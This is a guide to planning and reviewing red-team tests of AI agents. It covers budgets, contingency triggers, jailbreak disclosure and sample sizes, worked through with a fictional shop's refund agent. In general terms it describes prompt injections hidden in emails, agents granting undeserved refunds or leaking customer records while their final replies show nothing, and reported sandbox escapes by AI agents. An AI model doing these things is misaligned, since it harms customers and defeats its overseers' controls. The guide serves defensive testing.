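The testers may discover partway through that the judge makes more mistakes than they thought. To catch this, a person can check 30 of its verdicts each day, half of them on replies that it flagged. If four or more are wrong, the testers stop using the automatic count. A judge that is wrong on 5% of verdicts sampled this way would trigger this rule by chance on about 6% of days, while one that is wrong on 20% would trigger it on 88%. If the testers have kept every transcript, they can run a better judge on them without repeating the attacks. Otherwise, they can report only the number of leaks that a person has confirmed, as a minimum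 for the total.

#### An overspent budget

The planner can forecast the final cost with

forecast = money spent so far / share of the work finished.

If the streaming service has spent $12,000 of its $30,000 budget and finished a quarter of the work, the forecast total cost is $48,000. It is better to cut costs by dropping whole scenarios, in an order that the head of product agreed before the test, and to list them in the report as untested. The usual temptation is to save money on checking and writing up instead. In Ofcom's example, that work took nearly a third of the staff time, so about the same share of the staff budget should remain when the attacks end.

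#### A sample table

The streaming service's contingency table might look like this:

| Problem | Trigger | Response | Person responsible | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe finding | One message reveals three unaired endings | Tell the engineers that day and check the live service | Lead tester | Remove unaired plots from the live database |
| Harm outside the scope | Contact with an unlisted system, or with any real customer's data | Stop all runs, save the logs and warn the owner | Privacy officer | Ask the hosting company or national response team to pass on the warning |
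| Changed model or lost access | New version number, a shift of 22 points in the control attack, or four hours without access | Separate the results by version and rerun a sample | Lead tester | Extend the end date, or list the untested scenarios |
| Recognition of the test | Mentions of a test in 5% of transcripts | Send matched pairs of attacks | Analyst | Report both success rates |
| Unreliable judge | Four wrong verdicts in a daily sample of 30 | Stop the automatic count and judge the transcripts again | Analyst | Count only the leaks that a person has confirmed |
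| Overspent budget | Forecast 20% above the budget | Drop scenarios in the agreed order | Head of product | End the attacks and spend the rest on the report |

Each person in the table needs a deputy for nights and holidays. Before the first attack, the team should also practise stopping the test, because a 30-minute rule is useless if shutting down the runs takes two hours.

### Disclosing what the testers found

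A commissioned team reports its findings to the system's owner. If the weakness is in a supplier's model, the owner should tell the supplier, and if the attack works on other companies' models, those companies need to know too. The contract should explicitly allow these disclosures, because a broad confidentiality agreement may forbid them.

Independent researchers have fewer ways to report what they find. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research organisation MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argued in AI Frontiers that researchers lack a safe channel for reporting jailbreaks. They found concrete reporting routes at only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies accept reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only through reward programmes whose confidentiality terms have no end date. A participant may therefore never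 be free to warn a government or another developer. Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, often using unpublished criteria.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

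Anthropic runs a more open programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and they can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay, and it covers only one kind of harm.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave do this kind of testing, so they would benefit from the changes they want, but the terms they quote from the reward programmes support their complaint about confidentiality. The developers' best argument is that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed helps attackers. Google also says such problems take long-term work to fix, which would make a short deadline dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

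They propose keeping full prompts and harmful replies confidential, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is repaired or an agreed period has passed. Even a general description can give away too much, so before publishing, the testers could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the attack to try to reconstruct it from the draft. If she succeeds, they need to remove some of the detail.

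There is no standard waiting period before publishing a jailbreak. For ordinary software flaws, Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center, which brokers such reports, normally waits 45. A planner could start from 90 days and shorten the wait if attackers are already using the jailbreak, or lengthen it if a retest shows that the fix failed. If several developers are affected, the period should start when the last of them is warned.

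For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and publish how long repairs take. University researchers took a step towards this in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center. A clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working attacks, so it would need very good security.

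The streaming service can manage with an email address that someone checks every day, a promise to reply within three working days, and permission for researchers to publish once the finale has aired and engineers have fixed the filter.

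## A complete plan worked through and checked

Suppose an online furniture shop is about to launch a customer-service agent that reads customers' email and can issue refunds. The shop and all its figures below are fictional. Its head of customer service must decide whether to launch the agent, and she has $120,000 for a red-team campaign to inform that decision.

| Item | Budget | What it pays for |
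|---|---|---|
| Testers | $72,000 | 720 hours at $100 an hour, or three people for six weeks |
| Computing | $12,000 | Running the agent and the attack software |
| Labelling | $9,000 | 150 hours at $60 an hour, enough to check 1,800 replies at five minutes each |
| Test environment | $9,000 | An isolated copy with invented customers and a dummy payment system |
| Reserve | $18,000 | Contingencies |

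If the testers divide their time like the team in Ofcom's example, only about 280 of the 720 hours will go to attacks.

### Choosing between three scenarios

In scenario A, the agent pays refunds to people who aren't entitled to them. In scenario B, it leaks customer records, and in scenario C, it sends offensive replies. The planner estimates the input-output ratio for each, using the formula from the cost section.

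| | A: wrongful refunds | B: leaked records | C: offensive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Loss averted by a repair | $500,000 | $2 million | $300,000 |
| Chance of finding the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected return | $160,000 | $100,000 | $7,500 |
| Cost | $40,000 | $35,000 | $27,000 |
| Ratio | 4.0 | 2.9 | 0.28 |

The three tests would cost $102,000, the whole budget apart from the reserve. Test C returns only 28 cents per dollar, so the planner cuts it to a $3,000 probe of 50 messages and moves the other $24,000 to test B. She expects the extra work to raise the chance of finding a leak from 0.5 to 0.7. That adds 0.1 × 0.2 × $2 million, or $40,000, to the expected return, while cutting C reduces it by at most $7,500.

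A has the highest ratio, but it covers only the first $40,000 spent there. The testers already expect to find 80% of the flaws in A, and the remaining ones are probably the hardest to find. An extra percentage point of detection is worth $2,000 in both A and B, so even if another $24,000 raised detection in A to 90%, the gain would be worth only $20,000.

The increase to 0.7 is a guess, so the planner should work out how small the increase could be and still justify the extra $24,000. The spending pays for itself if it raises B's detection by at least 12 percentage points. It is better than leaving the money in C even if B's detection rises by only four points.

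The $3,000 probe is harder to justify, because it is worth its cost only if it has at least a 20% chance of finding a flaw. The planner keeps it because the 5% chance of a flaw in C is also a guess. If several of the 50 messages get offensive replies, she will know the guess was far too low.

### Checking the estimates against evidence

The estimated 40% chance of a flaw in A may be too low. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested support agents for simulated companies, including an airline. None of the agents paid out when a ticket contained a blunt instruction to override the system. But when ineligible customers asked politely, roughly nine in ten agents gave them money, even if their own files contained the rule against it. At a 90% chance of a flaw, A's ratio would rise from 4 to 9.

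This result may not apply to the shop, because it comes from a few kinds of request and all those agents ran on the same language model. But the cause is easy to check. Most of the agents that refused had been built to work through a list of conditions before paying, so the planner should ask the engineers whether anything besides the model's own judgement checks that a customer is eligible. If nothing does, the engineers should add a check before the testers start, to avoid wasting $40,000 on discovering that it is missing.

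For B, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the global average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. If there is a 50% chance that someone would exploit the shop's flaw, and a repair would prevent 80% of the damage, the repair would avert an expected loss of about $2 million. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) gives a United States average of about $11.5 million, which would raise that to $4.6 million. Both averages come from a study of 602 organisations that had suffered breaches. A small shop whose agent reveals one record at a time might lose far less.

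The planner therefore recalculates with a loss for B that is five times lower and five times higher.

| Loss averted in B | Ratio for the original $35,000 test | Return on the extra $24,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 0.57 | $8,000 | Test A fully and give B and C small probes |
| $2 million | 2.9 | $40,000 | Move $24,000 from C to B |
| $10 million | 14.3 | $200,000 | Put B first, and consider moving money from A as well |

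At the lowest figure, the extra $24,000 would lose money in either B or C, though slightly less in B. With a $3,000 probe for each, the shop would spend $46,000 and keep $56,000. At the highest figure, a percentage point of detection is worth $10,000 in B and $2,000 in A, so the planner should move testers from A to B until an extra point costs five times as much in B. The full test of A is worth paying for in all three cases. The original test of B is worth its cost only if the loss is above $700,000, so the planner should investigate the size of that loss before signing a contract.

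### Comparing the campaign with a simpler precaution

These ratios assume that the shop would otherwise launch the agent untested, with an expected loss of $415,000. The shop could instead have employees approve every refund and read every reply for the first year. Suppose this takes four people, costs $280,000 and prevents all three kinds of loss.

The revised campaign costs $102,000 and is expected to avert $300,000 of the $415,000, ignoring the small return from C. Adding the remaining $115,000 brings the total cost to $217,000, which is $198,000 less than an untested launch but only $63,000 less than hiring the four employees. If three employees could do the work for $210,000, the shop should hire them instead of running the campaign.

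### Defining failure

The shop needs a definition of a wrongful refund that two judges would apply in the same way. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives eight rules for an agent that handles refunds at an online retailer. Under three of these rules, the agent must verify who the customer is, confirm that the customer is eligible before moving any money, and refund exactly the authorised amount. The shop counts a refund as wrongful if the agent breaks any of these three.

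The agent could also do damage just by promising a refund. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and the agent fails if it promises the money. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for their chatbots' errors. The shop therefore counts a written promise of an undeserved refund as a wrongful refund.

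A leak is serious if it reveals any information about another customer, and minor if it reveals an internal note about the customer who is writing. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a refund case in which an agent reminded itself not to reveal the internal flags on a customer's profile, then put details from the profile in its reply.

The shop's judges should check the dummy payment system and the database logs for every attempt, because they can't rely on the agent's replies alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest that CAISI analysed, in which attackers hid instructions in material such as emails and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Participants managed this 8,648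 times.

### Sample size

By the rule of three, about 300 independent attempts without a success put the success rate below 1%, at 95% confidence. But testers usually write a few basic requests and then reword them, and reworded requests tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur recommends a standard correction:

effective attempts = attempts / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*],

where *m* is the number of versions of each basic request. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if the versions behave like unrelated requests and 1 if they always give the same result.

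The shop plans 600 attempts for A and 600 for B, with each set made up of 60 basic requests in ten versions. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 600 attempts are equivalent to 600 / 1.9, or about 316 independent ones, which is just enough. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 109, and a clean result would put the rate below about 2.8%. Writing more basic requests would help more than adding versions of the same ones. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate.

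The testers will also attack the agent freely, adapting each message to the last reply. Kaur argues that a tester who sends a hundred messages this way has carried out one trial, because the messages depend on each other. The shop's three testers should therefore work independently at first, which gives three trials, and the report should list their results separately from the 600 planned attempts.

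A rate below 1% is reassuring for refunds but less so for leaks. If 20,000 ineligible customers a year ask for an average of $50 each, a 1% success rate costs the shop $10,000. An attacker looking for customer records may need only one success, and at 1% she has a 63% chance of getting it within 100 independent emails. Even with a clean result for B, the shop therefore has to limit how many emails the agent will answer from one sender.

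The contest results also suggest that at least one attack will probably succeed. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, 316 independent attempts have about an 80% chance of producing at least one success. But newer models should resist attacks better, and the contestants could see the conversation they were attacking, which a real attacker usually can't.

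### When to stop

The testers stop the planned attempts in A after the fourth confirmed wrongful refund, and in B after the first confirmed leak of another customer's record. Either result postpones the launch, so the testers spend the remaining time looking for variants.

For a clean result, the testers must complete all 600 attempts in each scenario. They can't add easier attempts after a failure to bring the success rate down. In the free attacks, a tester who has used at least half of her hours can stop after three working days without finding a new weakness.

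### Three contingency triggers

The plan has three triggers, each with a limit on how much of the $18,000 reserve the response can use.

| Trigger | Response | Person responsible | Fallback | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test copy contacts an address that isn't on the agreed list | Stop all runs, save the logs and warn the owner | Security engineer | Disconnect the test network | $8,000 |
| The supplier changes the model | Repeat 100 attempts in A and 100 in B | Lead tester | Report the earlier results for the old version only | $6,000 |
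| The judge and the system logs disagree on more than 5% of a day's attempts | A person labels that day's attempts again | Analyst | Count only the failures that a person has confirmed | $4,000 |

The trigger for outside contact uses the shop's own network records because the victim may take days to notice an intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) describes a recent case at WorkOS, a software company. According to the researcher responsible, an AI agent escaped its test environment during a hacking benchmark. The agent first entered an internal sales tool on 25 October, but WorkOS did not notice until 30 October, when the agent was retrieving customer records in bulk.

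A copy's isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that during an outside test, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The shop should keep real customer data off the machine that runs the test, even if the agent isn't supposed to be able to reach that data.

### Results and launch decisions

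The head of customer service signs the following table before the first attack. If more than one row applies, she follows the strictest decision.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| All attempts complete, with no wrongful refund or leak | Launch, with daily limits on refunds and on emails from one sender |
| One to three wrongful refunds | Launch, but an employee approves every refund until a repair passes a retest |
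| Four or more wrongful refunds | Postpone until a repair passes 600 new attempts |
| Internal notes revealed to the customer they describe | Launch once a repair passes 100 new attempts |
| Any record of another customer revealed | Postpone until a repair passes 600 new attempts and a second round of free attacks |
| An offensive reply in the 50-message probe | Add a filter for outgoing messages before the launch |
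| Attempts unfinished, or fewer than six of ten planted flaws found in A or B | Treat the agent as untested, and have employees approve everything |

The table is stricter about leaks than about refunds because a missed leak would cost four times as much. Kaur argues more generally that the cost of a wrong launch relative to that of an unnecessary delay should determine how much evidence a clean result has to provide.

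A clean result would lower the chance of a flaw from 40% to about 12% in A and from 10% to about 3% in B. These remaining risks and the untested part of C leave an expected loss of about $138,000. The head of customer service can accept this loss because having employees approve everything would cost $280,000.

The last row protects her from a weak red team, but bad luck can also trigger it. Testers who find 70% of flaws on average would find fewer than six of ten planted flaws about 15% of the time. The shop could then plant ten more before discarding the results.

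The retests can show that a repaired agent rarely fails, but not that it is slightly better than before. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,700 attempts on each version to reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### Ten questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can put these questions to the shop's plan, or to the report on any finished campaign.

1. *Which decision depends on the result, and who makes it?* The warning sign is a plan that leads to the same decision whatever the testers find, or has no row for an unfinished test.

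2. *Which version did the testers attack?* A product name alone isn't enough. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic notes throughout the system card which of them it tested. If a report doesn't do this, the reviewer can't tell whether the result applies to the product on sale.

3. *Could the attacker get the same thing more easily?* A plan that covers only the language model has probably missed something. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) lists this as a common failure, along with ignoring easier routes and inventing attackers without evidence about real ones. If customers can get undeserved refunds by telephoning the shop, repairing the agent will save much less than $500,000.

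4. *Would a successful attack do any harm?* The reviewer should read 20 of the test requests. If an honest employee would grant several of them, the success rate is partly a measure of good service.

5. *How many attempts does the success rate cover?* A percentage without this number is close to useless. The Decoder reports a success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test. That looks worse than the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 in the contest, but 0.5% per attempt would become about 7% over 15 independent attempts. The unit matters too. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful reply from Claude 2, but it had sampled five replies to each prompt. As Kaur points out, readers can't work out from this how often a single reply was harmful.

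6. *How often was the judge wrong?* A report should worry the reviewer if it gives one success rate and no human check. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, a language model judged that 19.6% of attacks had succeeded, while fixed rules gave 15.4%. A new filter could easily have a smaller effect than that difference.

7. *Would these testers have found a flaw?* A clean result means little if nobody has tried the same methods on a system with known flaws. According to Kaur, developers often have such a system but almost never report how well the methods work on it. The reviewer should also ask how often the methods raise an alarm about a sound system.

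8. *What did the team settle before seeing the results?* Totals that don't match the plan are a bad sign. If the shop planned 600 attempts and reports on 540, the other 60 may have been crashes, or somebody may have dropped inconvenient results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers state in advance how they will treat refused and malformed replies. They also disclose how many versions of their prompts they tried in pilot tests.

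9. *Does the choice of scenarios survive a bad guess?* The warning sign is a single figure for each loss, with no range, especially if it comes from a company that sells the test. In the shop's plan, the case for A is strong, but the case for B depends on a loss that nobody has measured.

10. *Who would notice if the test went wrong?* A plan is inadequate if its only alarm is a complaint from outside. The reviewer can ask the person named in the contingency table to stop a run while she watches.
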